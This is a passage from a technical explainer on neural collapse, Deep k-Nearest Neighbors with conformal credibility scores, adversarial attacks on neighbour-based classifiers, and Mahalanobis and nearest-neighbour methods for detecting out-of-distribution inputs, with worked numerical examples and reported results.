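Linear layers show why. If the product of L matrices has to stretch space by the factors σ_1, σ_2 and so on, the smallest possible average penalty per matrix is Σ σ_i^(2/L). As L grows, each term approaches 1 regardless of σ_i, so the penalty ends up counting dimensions. Ten class means at equal angles need nine dimensions. Ten points evenly spaced on a circle need only two, and a linear rule can still separate each from the rest, although neighbouring classes are just 36 degrees apart. To get the same gap of 1 between logits, the circle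 needs stretch factors of 26.2, compared with 1 for the equal-angle arrangement. (The free representations count as one of the matrices.)

| Matrices multiplied | Penalty, equal angles | Penalty, circle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 52.4 |
| 4 | 9 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 9 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 9 | 3.8 |

From five matrices on, the circle is cheaper.

Rupa, however, cites a proof that collapse is optimal in ResNets and transformers trained with weight decay. The proof concerns the penultimate layer, where collapse becomes closer to exact as the network gets deeper. The two results can be reconciled because every layer in a plain network needs weights for each dimension it passes on. A residual connection passes on the whole vector without using weights, so there is less reason to reduce the number of dimensions.

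The low-rank argument is also an objection only to the equal angles, since every class on the circle still shrinks to a single point. When inputs are compared, though, some pairs of classes would be much easier to confuse than others.

### The optimiser

Training may not reach an optimum even when one exists. In *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained two convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with six optimisers, in more than 3,900 runs. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, produced neural collapse, but AdamW, a popular variant of Adam, did not. Adam and AdamW differ only in how they apply weight decay. Adam adds it to the gradient before adapting the step sizes, while AdamW shrinks the weights separately.

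The final values for a small ResNet on Fashion-MNIST show what "did not" means (0 would be perfect collapse in every column):

| Optimiser | Variation within classes | Departure from equal angles | Mismatch of weights and means |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Adam | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Even with AdamW, variation within classes fell by 97% from its value before training, but the classes were less compact and largely lacked the symmetric geometry. Anyone using class means from such a network should first check that the nearest-class-mean rule gives the same classifications as the network.

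Because finite training never brings these numbers to exactly zero, Zhao and colleagues analysed a simpler quantity, the sum of the last layer's weight vectors over all classes. Full collapse requires this sum to be zero. The gradients of the usual loss cancel when added over the classes, so in SGD only weight decay changes the sum, shrinking it exponentially. Adaptive step sizes prevent this cancellation. For a simplified version of AdamW that uses only the sign of each gradient, they proved that the sum settles at a nonzero value in the unconstrained-features model. For the corresponding version of Adam, the sum first grows and then vanishes as the learning rate falls.

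Collapse also depends on the amount of weight decay and the choice of loss. Rupa found that too much weight decay with Adam also prevented collapse. With the usual loss alone, the spread ratio stayed above 0.076 for 600 passes through the data, even though the network had classified every training image correctly since the tenth pass. The ratio fell below 0.01 only when Rupa switched to squared error. Perfect training accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network has collapsed.

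### How far new images follow

Nearly all of these measurements use training images, but a method for comparing new inputs also needs the representations of those inputs to be close to those of their correct class. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) distinguishes two versions of collapse on test data. In the strong version, the representation of every new image converges to the mean of its correct class. The weak version only requires it to converge to one of C points, not necessarily the one for its correct class.

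Strong collapse can't be a general property of training. The definition applies to training sets of any size, so a network trained on ten images would have to place every new image correctly. Weak collapse is possible in principle, but Hui and colleagues didn't find it. They trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five datasets until the training loss was close to zero. In every case, the test images remained substantially spread out, much more so than the training images. As the CIFAR-10 training set grew from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the spread of the test images fell while that of the training images rose, so tighter training classes were not a sign of tighter test classes.

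The nearest-class-mean rule holds better on test images than collapse does. Papyan and colleagues applied the rule to test images, using the class means of the training images, and its disagreement with the network fell towards zero as training went on. This can happen even when test images don't collapse, because the rule depends only on which mean is nearest. Suppose the cat and dog means are 10 units apart and every training cat lies within 0.1 units of the cat mean. A new cat 4 units from the cat mean, on the line towards the dog mean, is still closer to the cat mean, so the rule and the network both classify it as a cat, even though it is at least 40 times as far from that mean as any training cat.

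The nearest-class-mean rule can agree with the network and still be wrong. The ResNet's final test accuracy on ImageNet was 64.5%, so if the rule agreed with it on every test image, more than a third of those images would be nearest to the wrong class mean.

A threshold for "too far from the training data" therefore has to be set using held-out images. A threshold based on the distances between training images would reject the new cat and most other ordinary new images. Strong collapse also makes individual neighbours less informative. If all the training cats sit at almost the same point, they are almost equally far from any new image, and tiny leftover differences determine which one is nearest.

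## Checking a prediction against neighbours at every layer

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN) compares a new input with the training data at every layer of a trained classifier. At each layer it finds the closest training examples and counts how many have a different label from the one proposed for the input. It then adds up the counts across layers and compares the total with the totals for held-out examples to see whether it is unusually high. Papernot and McDaniel proposed the method in 2018 to measure how well the training data support a prediction. They also hoped it would resist deliberately altered images and that people could use the neighbours to understand a prediction.

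### The algorithm

The preparation happens only once:

1. Run every training example through the network and store its representation at every layer, with its label.
2. For each layer, build an index for looking up a vector's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity.
3. Take a calibration set of labelled examples that played no part in training. For each one, find the k nearest training examples at every layer and count the neighbours whose label differs from its own.

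That count is the calibration example's nonconformity score. The label of a new input x is unknown, so DkNN computes a score for every possible label j:

α(x, j) = Σ_l (number of the k neighbours at layer l whose label is not j)

It then converts each score into a p-value, the share of calibration examples that fit the training data no better:

p_j(x) = (number of calibration scores ≥ α(x, j)) / (number of calibration scores)

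The prediction is the label with the highest p-value, and that p-value is the credibility. The confidence is 1 minus the second-highest p-value. The prediction comes from the neighbours, so it can differ from the network's own prediction.

Calibration is necessary because a raw count of disagreeing neighbours has no fixed meaning. Forty out of 300 may be ordinary for street photographs but exceptional for neatly written digits. The calibration examples must also be new to the network, because training examples often lie much closer to their class than new ones do, and their scores would make most new inputs look strange.

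An exact search compares the input with every stored vector. To save time, Papernot and McDaniel used locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts vectors into buckets so that similar ones tend to land together. The simplest version for cosine similarity (theirs was more elaborate) draws random flat boundaries through the origin and puts two vectors in the same bucket if they are on the same side of every boundary. Two vectors 18 degrees apart are on the same side of a random boundary 90% of the time, and two at right angles 50% of the time. With ten boundaries, the first pair has a 35% chance of sharing a bucket and the second a 0.1% chance. With 20 independent sets of ten boundaries, the first pair almost certainly shares a bucket at least once, while the second has only a 2% chance. The search then compares the input only with vectors in its own buckets, though it may miss a few true neighbours.

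### Two inputs with the same confidence

Suppose a network has three layers and three classes, k is 5, and ten calibration examples have scores of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6 and 9. The table shows four new inputs, with the labels of their neighbours at each layer:

| Input | Neighbours, layer by layer | Scores for A, B, C | p-values for A, B, C | Credibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
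| One | AAABC, AAAAB, AAAAA | 3, 13, 14 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two | ABBCC, AABCC, AAAAC | 8, 12, 10 | 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Three | AAABB, AAABB, AAABB | 6, 9, 15 | 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Four | AABBC, ABBCC, AABCC | 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the first input, two neighbours have a label other than A at the first layer, one at the second and none at the third, so A scores 3. Five of the ten calibration scores are at least 3, which gives a credibility of 0.5. For the second input, A scores 8. Only one calibration score is at least 8, so the credibility is 0.1.

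Confidence is 1 for both inputs because no calibration example scored as high as B or C does here. Confidence measures how clearly the calibration data rule out the other labels. Credibility measures whether the winning label itself fits normally, and for input two it barely does.

Confidence is nearly always high because two labels can't both have more than half of the neighbours. The runner-up's score is therefore at least half the total number of neighbours, which here means at least 8 out of 15. Only one calibration score is that high, so confidence can't fall below 0.9. Input four has a confidence of 1 although its neighbours are split evenly and give no basis for choosing a label. Papernot and McDaniel found high confidence on a large majority of their inputs and concentrated on credibility.

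### What the conformal guarantee covers

The p-values come from conformal prediction, a general method for attaching error rates to predictions. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) explains how it turns any nonconformity score into a set of plausible labels. For a chosen error rate ε, the set contains every label whose p-value is above ε. It includes the true label with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever distribution the data come from. A crude score makes the sets larger but doesn't weaken this guarantee. The original procedure would require retraining the network for every new input, so DkNN uses a variant that trains it once and calibrates on held-out data.

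The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new example to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but photographs from an old camera followed by photographs from a new one may not be. If the ten calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, the new example's score for its true label is equally likely to take any rank among the eleven, so it is the single highest at most one time in eleven.

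DkNN's formula departs slightly from the version that has this guarantee. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines the p-value with the new example included in both counts:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ the new score) / (1 + number of calibration scores)

Without the added 1s, a true label can get a p-value of 0, which would exclude it at every error rate. In the example, this could happen in up to one case in 11. With 750 calibration examples, it could happen in only up to one in 751, so omitting the 1s hardly matters in practice.

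With the corrected formula, A has a p-value of 0.55 for input one and 0.18 for input two, while B and C have 0.09 in both cases:

| Error rate ε | Set for input one | Set for input two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 0.10 | A | A |
| 0.20 | A | empty |

The sets at an error rate of 0.05 contain every label because ten calibration examples can't produce a p-value below 0.09. Excluding any label at that error rate requires at least 19 examples. The last row shows that credibility can also be read as the smallest error rate at which the set is empty, which is how *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines it.

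This also limits false alarms. Credibility is the highest p-value of any label, so it is never lower than the p-value of the true label. At most 5% of ordinary inputs can therefore have a credibility of 0.05 or less. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes the same kind of error control for outlier detection in general.

The guarantee does not limit how many unfamiliar inputs the method misses. An OOD input is not exchangeable with the calibration examples, so its credibility depends entirely on where the network places it. For example, the network that put dogs among the cats in its penultimate layer would give many dogs only cat neighbours there.

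The limit on false alarms also depends on the calibration data. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that outliers among the calibration examples often inflate p-values, which makes new outliers harder to detect. If two outliers with scores of 12 and 13 were added to the calibration set above, input two's credibility would rise from 0.1 to 0.25.

The limit on false alarms is also an average over possible calibration sets. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the p-values of new inputs depend on one another because they all use the same calibration set. An unlucky set produces too many false alarms for as long as it stays in use. With 750 calibration examples, no tied scores and a threshold of 0.05, the actual false alarm rate would usually be between about 3.5% and 6.5%. Bates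 and colleagues developed p-values with a stronger guarantee that holds for the particular calibration data at hand.

### Why credibility is not the probability of being right

A credibility of 0.5 for input one means that half of the calibration examples fit the training data no better than this input does. It is not the probability that A is correct, which may well be close to 1 because B and C have almost no support.

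For ordinary inputs, the true label's p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if there are no ties, however accurate the network is, so even a classifier that never made a mistake would have a credibility below 0.5 on about half its inputs. In practice, many calibration examples tie at a score of 0, which raises the average credibility somewhat. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, rebuilt DkNN for handwritten digits and found an average credibility of 0.66 on clean test images, although 98.8% of the predictions were right.

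The same caution applies to the prediction sets. As Shafer and Vovk explain, a 95% guarantee describes the procedure before anyone has seen the data. Once the set is known, 95% may no longer be a sensible probability that it contains the true label, since an empty set never does and a set of every possible label always does.

Credibility is a p-value, but Papernot and McDaniel treated it much like the probability that a prediction is correct in part of their evaluation. They grouped test images by credibility and plotted each group's accuracy, which would ideally equal its credibility. On ordinary images, softmax confidence came closer to this ideal. In DkNN's favour, they argued that softmax confidence was above 0.8 for nearly all images, while credibility used more of the range on difficult data. But p-values spread over the range by design, so this is weak evidence that low credibility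 picks out the difficult images.

According to *Hedging predictions in machine learning*, low credibility means that either the training set is not a random sample or the new object isn't representative of it, as when a system trained on digits receives a letter. Papernot and McDaniel's evaluation included this case.

### Tests on digits and traffic signs

They tested DkNN on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes). The networks were small, with three convolutional layers followed by one or two fully connected ones. They searched over settings and chose k = 75 and calibration sets of 750 images (850 for the traffic signs), which they took from the test data and excluded from the evaluation.

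Replacing the network's prediction with DkNN's barely changed accuracy. It fell from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, but rose from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN and from 93.4% to 93.6% on the traffic signs.

For unfamiliar inputs, they used images from other datasets and test images rotated by 45 degrees. NotMNIST consists of letters from A to J in computer fonts:

| Training data | New images | Mean DkNN credibility | Mean top softmax probability |
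|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NotMNIST | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | Rotated MNIST | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN | Rotated SVHN | 18% | 33% |

Credibility was lower than softmax probability in every case, and a detector should give unfamiliar images low scores. But the two scores are on different scales, and ordinary images also have much lower credibility than softmax probability. A fair comparison would measure how well each score separates unfamiliar images from ordinary ones, for example by AUROC. The average alone can be badly misleading, as Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment with random noise showed.

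High credibility helped find labelling errors. Papernot and McDaniel looked for test images where DkNN disagreed with the dataset's label and gave its own label high credibility. They found a 4 labelled as a 9 in MNIST and a 5 labelled as a 1 in SVHN. Other images were ambiguous, such as a digit that the writer had apparently corrected from a 5 to a 0. They found no labelling errors among the traffic signs. They showed selected examples and didn't report what share of the flagged images had wrong labels, so it is unclear how many images a person would have to check to find each error.

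These datasets also suit a method that gives every layer equal weight. Doimo and colleagues trained ResNet-152 on handwritten digits and found that 78% of an image's neighbours shared its class even when they compared raw pixels. On ImageNet, at most 10% did in any layer up to layer 142. With 30 neighbours per layer, those 142 layers would add more than 3,800 neighbours from other classes to a typical photograph's score, while the remaining 11 could add at most 330. Variation in colour or background could outweigh the evidence from the layers that group images by class, and hubs would add the same votes to most photographs' scores.

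### Attacks on the neighbour search

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Papernot and McDaniel expected DkNN to help because such an input starts out close to its true class and moves to the wrong one only as it passes through the layers. Its neighbours in the early layers should then contradict the final answer. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018), which adapted DkNN to text, similarly argues that it is hard to alter an input in a way that changes its neighbours at every layer.

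The first results looked promising. Papernot and McDaniel used three standard attacks on each dataset and compared the accuracy of the network with that of DkNN:

| Dataset | Network, under three attacks | DkNN, on the same images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.7–27.1% | 16.8–94.4% |
| SVHN | 4.7–9.3% | 17.9–80.5% |
| GTSRB | 3.0–12.3% | 13.6–74.5% |

Most of DkNN's wrong answers also had low credibility. These attacks targeted only the network, but a real attacker might know about the neighbour search, so Papernot and McDaniel also attacked the representations. This attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images and 70.0% of SVHN images, but they argued that the successful images had become ambiguous or had come to resemble the wrong digit.

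Sitawarin and Wagner designed a stronger attack for DkNN. When no pixel could change by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, their attack cut accuracy on MNIST from 98.8% to 17.4%, usually without changing which digit a person would see. An earlier attack had left accuracy at 88.9% under the same limit. With a limit of 0.3, the new attack reduced accuracy to zero.

An attack doesn't have to change the neighbours at every layer, because DkNN adds up the disagreement across layers. In one published example, most of the first layer's neighbours still had the correct label, but almost all of the last layer's had the wrong one. With four layers and k = 75, suppose that all the neighbours at the first layer have the correct label and all those at the other three share the same wrong label. Then 75 neighbours disagree with the wrong label and 225 disagree with the correct one, so DkNN predicts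 the wrong label.

Credibility did not solve the problem either. Most of the altered images had a credibility below 0.1, but rejecting everything below that threshold still let 28% of them pass, or 43% with the larger changes. The threshold also rejected enough clean images to lower accuracy on them to 91.2%. Some loss is expected, because a p-value threshold of 0.1 can flag up to about a tenth of ordinary inputs. Sitawarin and Wagner had not designed the attack to raise credibility, and they expected more images to pass if it were tuned to do so. They still considered credibility a more robust warning than the softmax score.

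#### Adding other defences

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, then tried searching for neighbours at a single layer. They measured the average size of the change needed to fool each classifier, as the Euclidean length of the difference between the two images. Some of the networks had undergone adversarial training, which means training on altered images with their correct labels:

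| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy, network alone / with neighbours | Change needed, network alone / with neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.8% / 98.7% | 1.47 / 2.11 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 94.7% / 97.3% | 2.91 / 3.04 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.0% / 93.0% | 0.21 / 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% / 79.5% | 1.24 / 2.30 |

The neighbour search helped in three of the four cases but made the ordinary CIFAR-10 network easier to fool. The figures with neighbours are upper limits, since a better attack might find smaller changes. One adversarially trained MNIST network looked very robust until a different attack fooled it with changes of about 2.0 on average.

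A mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on the attack. In the same paper, Sitawarin and Wagner used only the nearest neighbour and a network that can't increase the distance between any two inputs. Suppose the nearest example of the correct class is 3 units from the input's representation and the nearest example of any other class is 5 units away. A change of length δ to the image can raise the first distance and lower the second by at most δ each. The prediction therefore can't change unless δ is at least 1, which is half the gap between the two distances.

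At the network's first layer, this ruled out successful changes shorter than 0.5 for 80% of MNIST test images. At the deepest layer tested, it did so for only 27%. The same method applied directly to the pixels did slightly better, at 81%, so the network's representations added nothing to the guarantee. (They did raise clean accuracy, from 96.8% to 97.0% at the first layer and 97.5% at the deepest.)

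Wang, Chen and Hero (2021), in *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors*, combined adversarial training with a larger reference set that included altered copies of the training images. They started from a simplified DkNN that searched two layers, whose accuracy under attack was 0.06% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their changes raised this to 68.3% on MNIST and 50.5% on CIFAR-10. On clean images, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 97.9% for MNIST and from 91.8% to 78.4% for CIFAR-10. Most of the CIFAR-10 gain under attack came from adversarial training, which alone gave 46.7%. But the attack targeted the network's loss and not the neighbour search. DkNN's first tests had the same weakness, which made its results look too good.

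### Training the layers to mix their classes

DkNN works on an ordinary trained network, but one could also train the network to give more useful neighbours. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019) tried this in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* by training the hidden layers to mix the classes together, rather than taking the more obvious approach of pulling each class into a tight group.

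The soft nearest neighbour loss measures how thoroughly classes are mixed at a layer. For each example in a batch of b, imagine picking another example at random, with closer ones more likely. The loss is the average negative log probability of picking one of the same class:

loss = −(1/b) Σ_i log( Σ_{j≠i, y_j=y_i} e^(−‖r_i − r_j‖²/T) / Σ_{j≠i} e^(−‖r_i − r_j‖²/T) )

Here r_i is the representation of example i and y_i is its class. The temperature T controls how much distant examples count. Suppose T is 1 and an example has two neighbours, one of its own class at a squared distance of 1 and one of another class at a squared distance of 2. Their weights are 0.37 and 0.14, so the probability of picking the same-class neighbour is 0.73 and the loss for this example is 0.31. If the other neighbour were also at a squared distance of 1, the probability would fall to 0.5 and the loss would rise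 to 0.69.

Frosst and colleagues trained networks to keep the usual classification loss low while making the soft nearest neighbour loss high in the hidden layers. The final layer still had to separate the classes, but the earlier layers had to group images by features that several classes share. Average accuracy rose from 98.8% to 99.2% on MNIST and from 89.7% to 89.9% on CIFAR-10.

Mixing classes within a layer may help DkNN because DkNN counts the labels of an input's neighbours. If a layer groups each class into its own tight cluster, an unfamiliar image that lands near one cluster may have the same label on all 75 of its neighbours. In a layer with mixed classes, an image that lands in an arbitrary place is more likely to have neighbours with several different labels, so its credibility is lower. In tests on altered images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, credibility tracked accuracy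 more closely in networks with mixed classes than in ordinary ones.

The evidence is weaker for unfamiliar images that have not been deliberately altered. Frosst and colleagues showed a two-dimensional map in which CIFAR-10 images formed a separate group in a network trained on house numbers. Such maps distort distances, and this one used the logits instead of the hidden layers where the mixing took place. Frosst and colleagues also stated that they did not claim robustness to adversarial examples.

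The best direction for the loss may depend on the goal. Sitawarin and Wagner tried both directions for their single-layer defence and kept the version that separates the classes. It had the highest clean accuracy of their MNIST networks (99.4%), but it could be fooled with a smaller change to the input than any of the others.

### Storage and search

The MNIST network in Papernot and McDaniel's experiments produces 12,544 numbers at its first layer, 3,200 at its second, 128 at its third and 10 at its last, for a total of 15,882 per image. Storing them for 60,000 training images at four bytes per number takes about 3.8 gigabytes, 81 times as much as the images themselves. The first layer accounts for 79% of the total.

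Storing every layer in full is impractical for larger networks. For ResNet-50 and ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images, the averaged penultimate representations would take up about 10 gigabytes, but the grids they come from would take up more than 500 for that layer alone. Averaging every layer's grids would save most of the space but would discard where in the picture each feature appeared.

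Search time is easier to reduce than storage. An exact search of the MNIST index takes almost a billion multiplications per image, and this number grows in proportion to the size of the training set. Approximate methods need far less computation. Sitawarin and Wagner cite a system by Dubey and colleagues that searched more than a billion images this way, although it averaged the neighbours' softmax outputs instead of counting labels. They used exact search in their own experiments because they needed the correct order and distances for 75 neighbours.

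### Successors with a single layer

Later methods kept the calibration step but mostly dropped the search through every layer. *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (2025) applies credibility to models that analyse computer programs, because softmax probabilities can be high even for programs unlike those in the training data.

CONFINE, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses one layer and replaces DkNN's count with a ratio of distances:

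score = (average distance to the k nearest examples with the proposed label) / (average distance to the k nearest examples with any other label)

In 2026 its successor, CONFIDE, extended the method to language models with a classification layer. Vellore and Jha (2026) tested it in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* on BERT and RoBERTa models trained for tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. They removed misclassified training examples from the reference set to get cleaner neighbourhoods, but kept misclassified examples in the calibration set because removing them would break exchangeability.

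In one case from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the average distances to examples with the same label and with the other label were almost equal, between 0.16 and 0.17, so their ratio was close to 1 for either answer. CONFIDE returned both answers, with a credibility of 0.379.

On eight tasks, using CONFIDE instead of RoBERTa-base's own output raised accuracy by between 0 and 1.5 percentage points. Accuracy rose from 67.9% to 75.0% on CB, a small dataset, but fell from 74.7% to 43.0% on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task. Vellore and Jha searched for the best layer and number of neighbours on each task and report those results, so the gains may be somewhat too high. When they stored a vector for every token, the largest model ran out of memory on long texts, even with one layer.

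CONFIDE's results also show a limit of the standard conformal guarantee, which applies only to the average over all inputs. If 80% of inputs belong to one class and their prediction sets always contain the true label, overall coverage is 90% even if the sets for the other class contain the true label only half the time. With a very small BERT model on BoolQ, overall coverage was close to the target. But for the 1,237 questions whose answer was "false", the prediction sets left out "false" far too often, and the predicted answer was "true" for 906 of them.

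The usual remedy is to calibrate each class separately, comparing a proposed label only with calibration examples that have that label. For exchangeable data, this guarantees the chosen error rate within every class. It needs enough calibration examples of each class, which is difficult when some classes are rare. Vellore and Jha found that it helped considerably on BoolQ, but coverage of the "false" class was still too low at low error rates. Since the guarantee should have prevented this, the calibration and test examples were probably not exchangeable.

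Neither DkNN's count nor CONFIDE's ratio measures how far away the neighbours are. Every input has k nearest neighbours, however remote, and DkNN counts a remote neighbour the same as a close one. CONFIDE's ratio uses distances, but an input at distances of 0.1 and 0.2 from the two groups gets the same ratio, 0.5, as one at 0.4 and 0.8. An input far from all the training data can therefore get high credibility from either method, as long as it is clearly closer to one class than to the others.

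## Measuring how far an input lies from the training data

DkNN and CONFIDE can miss inputs that lie far from the training data. One way to detect such inputs is to model each class as a cluster and measure the distance from the input to the nearest cluster. Another is to measure the distance from the input to its k-th nearest training example, whatever that example's label. Both methods usually use only the penultimate layer.

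### A Gaussian for each class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, modelled each class as a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. Each class c has its own mean μ_c, but all classes share one covariance Σ, the within-class covariance of the training data. The density of a representation z under class c is

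p(z | c) = constant · e^(−M_c(z)/2), where M_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

M_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance from z to the mean of class c. The constant depends only on Σ, so it is the same for every class, and the class with the highest density has the smallest M_c. That smallest value is the OOD score.

Because of the factor Σ⁻¹, the Mahalanobis distance measures each direction in units of the data's spread in that direction. Suppose a class has mean (0, 0), a variance of 4 in the first coordinate and 0.25 in the second, and no correlation between them. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean, but the first is one standard deviation away and the second is four, so their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16.

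If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the probability of each class given z is a softmax of linear functions of z, just like the network's last layer. Lee and colleagues took this as a reason to expect Gaussian classes in trained networks. But a softmax layer does not imply Gaussian classes, because it can also separate classes of many other shapes.

In this derivation, the softmax probabilities don't depend on the term zᵀΣ⁻¹z, because it appears in every M_c and cancels when classes are compared. With two equally common classes, squared distances of 1 and 5 give the nearer class a probability of 0.88, and so do distances of 101 and 105. The Mahalanobis score, however, is 1 in the first case and 101 in the second.

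For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD images, the score had an AUROC of 0.939 and an FPR95 of 45.5%, compared with 0.899 and 67.5% for the top softmax probability. Lee and colleagues then shifted each image slightly towards its nearest class and used a weighted combination of layers. These changes reduced FPR95 to 3.6% when the settings were tuned on house numbers, but only to 24.2% when they were tuned on adversarial images.

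The model suits layers where each class forms a single cluster and all the clusters have a similar shape. Late layers often come close to this, but full neural collapse would make Σ zero, so it could not be inverted. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) adds 0.00001 to each variance so that the inverse always exists. It also concludes that CenterLoss, a training loss that pulls each class towards its centre, makes OOD detection worse.

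### Subtracting what all classes share

Mahalanobis distance adds up contributions from every direction, including those that have nothing to do with the class. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed subtracting the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without labels:

relative score = (smallest M_c) − M_0

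Here M_0 is the squared distance to the mean of the whole dataset, using the covariance of the whole dataset.

Suppose two equally common classes have means at −4 and 4 in one direction and identical means in 99 others, with a within-class variance of 1 in every direction. Unfamiliar inputs lie at 0 in the first direction and are distributed like ordinary inputs in the other 99. Their plain scores average 16 + 99 = 115. Ordinary inputs average 100 with a standard deviation of about 14, so the two sets of scores overlap heavily. The class Gaussians and the overall Gaussian are the same in the 99 shared directions, so subtracting M_0 exactly cancels what those directions add to the score. Unfamiliar inputs then score 16, while ordinary inputs average 0 with a standard deviation of about 1.4.

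The subtraction can also remove useful evidence. If an input looked ordinary in the first direction but lay ten standard deviations from the mean in one of the other 99, its plain score would rise by about 100, but its relative score would not change.

Ren and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-100 with images from CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar CIFAR-10 images were farther out than CIFAR-100 images in the 120 directions with the most variance, but not in the rest. The relative score raised AUROC from the plain score's 0.749 to 0.810, slightly above the softmax score's 0.801. With a vision transformer that had not been trained on CIFAR-100, it raised AUROC from 0.672 to 0.799. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the plain score was slightly better (0.944 against 0.931). Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had removed most of the features that familiar and unfamiliar images share.

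Further training can make the plain score less effective. On a genomics benchmark, its AUROC fell from 0.662 to 0.531 between two points in training, while the network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative score improved along with accuracy and then levelled off.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the best possible score for separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs is the ratio of their densities. The relative score approximates this ratio by using the overall Gaussian in place of the density of all unfamiliar inputs, which is unknown.

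### Distance to the k-th neighbour

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) measures distance without a Gaussian model. The method scales every penultimate-layer vector to unit length and stores the training vectors. A new input's score is the Euclidean distance from its vector to the k-th closest stored vector.

After scaling, the new input (3, 4) from the first worked example becomes (0.6, 0.8). Its distances to the four stored examples are 0 for A, 0.08 for B, 0.54 for D and 0.67 for C. The score is 0 with k = 1 and 0.54 with k = 3. A larger k makes the score less dependent on one oddly placed example. For ImageNet, Sun and colleagues chose k = 1,000, close to the number of training images per class, so an input gets a low score only if it is near a large part of a class or near several classes at once.

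Scaling the vectors to unit length lowered FPR95 by 61 percentage points on ImageNet. In the network tested, familiar images had longer vectors than unfamiliar ones, which can make familiar images look farther from their neighbours. For example, if a familiar image and its k-th neighbour both have vectors of length 10, at an angle of 60 degrees, they are 10 units apart. An unfamiliar image with a vector of length 5, at 70 degrees to its k-th neighbour's vector of length 10, is only 9.5 units from that neighbour. After scaling, the distances are 1.00 for the familiar image and 1.15 for the unfamiliar one, so the unfamiliar image is correctly the farther one.

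The neighbour score has a clear advantage over a Gaussian model when a class forms more than one cluster. If half the training cats lie near −5 on some axis and half near 5, their mean is at 0, where there are no cats. Ignoring scaling, a Gaussian model gives an input at 0 the best possible score for a cat, while the neighbour score is about 5. If each class has collapsed to a point, the neighbour score equals the distance to the nearest class mean, as long as k is no larger than the number of training examples in the class.

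Sun and colleagues proved that a threshold on the neighbour distance gives the same decisions as an optimal rule based on estimated densities, if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the regions where training data are sparse. Near-OOD inputs may break this assumption by clustering near particular classes.

In their tests on CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 29.2% for the neighbour score and 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis did much better on house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%) but much worse on photographs of places (83.5% against 47.8%). On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the FPR95 was 54.7% for the neighbour score, 87.4% for Mahalanobis and 67.0% for softmax.

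#### Memory and smaller reference sets

A Gaussian model of ResNet-50's penultimate layer needs 1,000 class means and one covariance matrix, which take up about 25 megabytes, whereas storing all the training vectors takes about 10 gigabytes. Sun and colleagues found that a random 1% of the training images, with k reduced to 10, worked as well as the full set, with an FPR95 of 54.3%.

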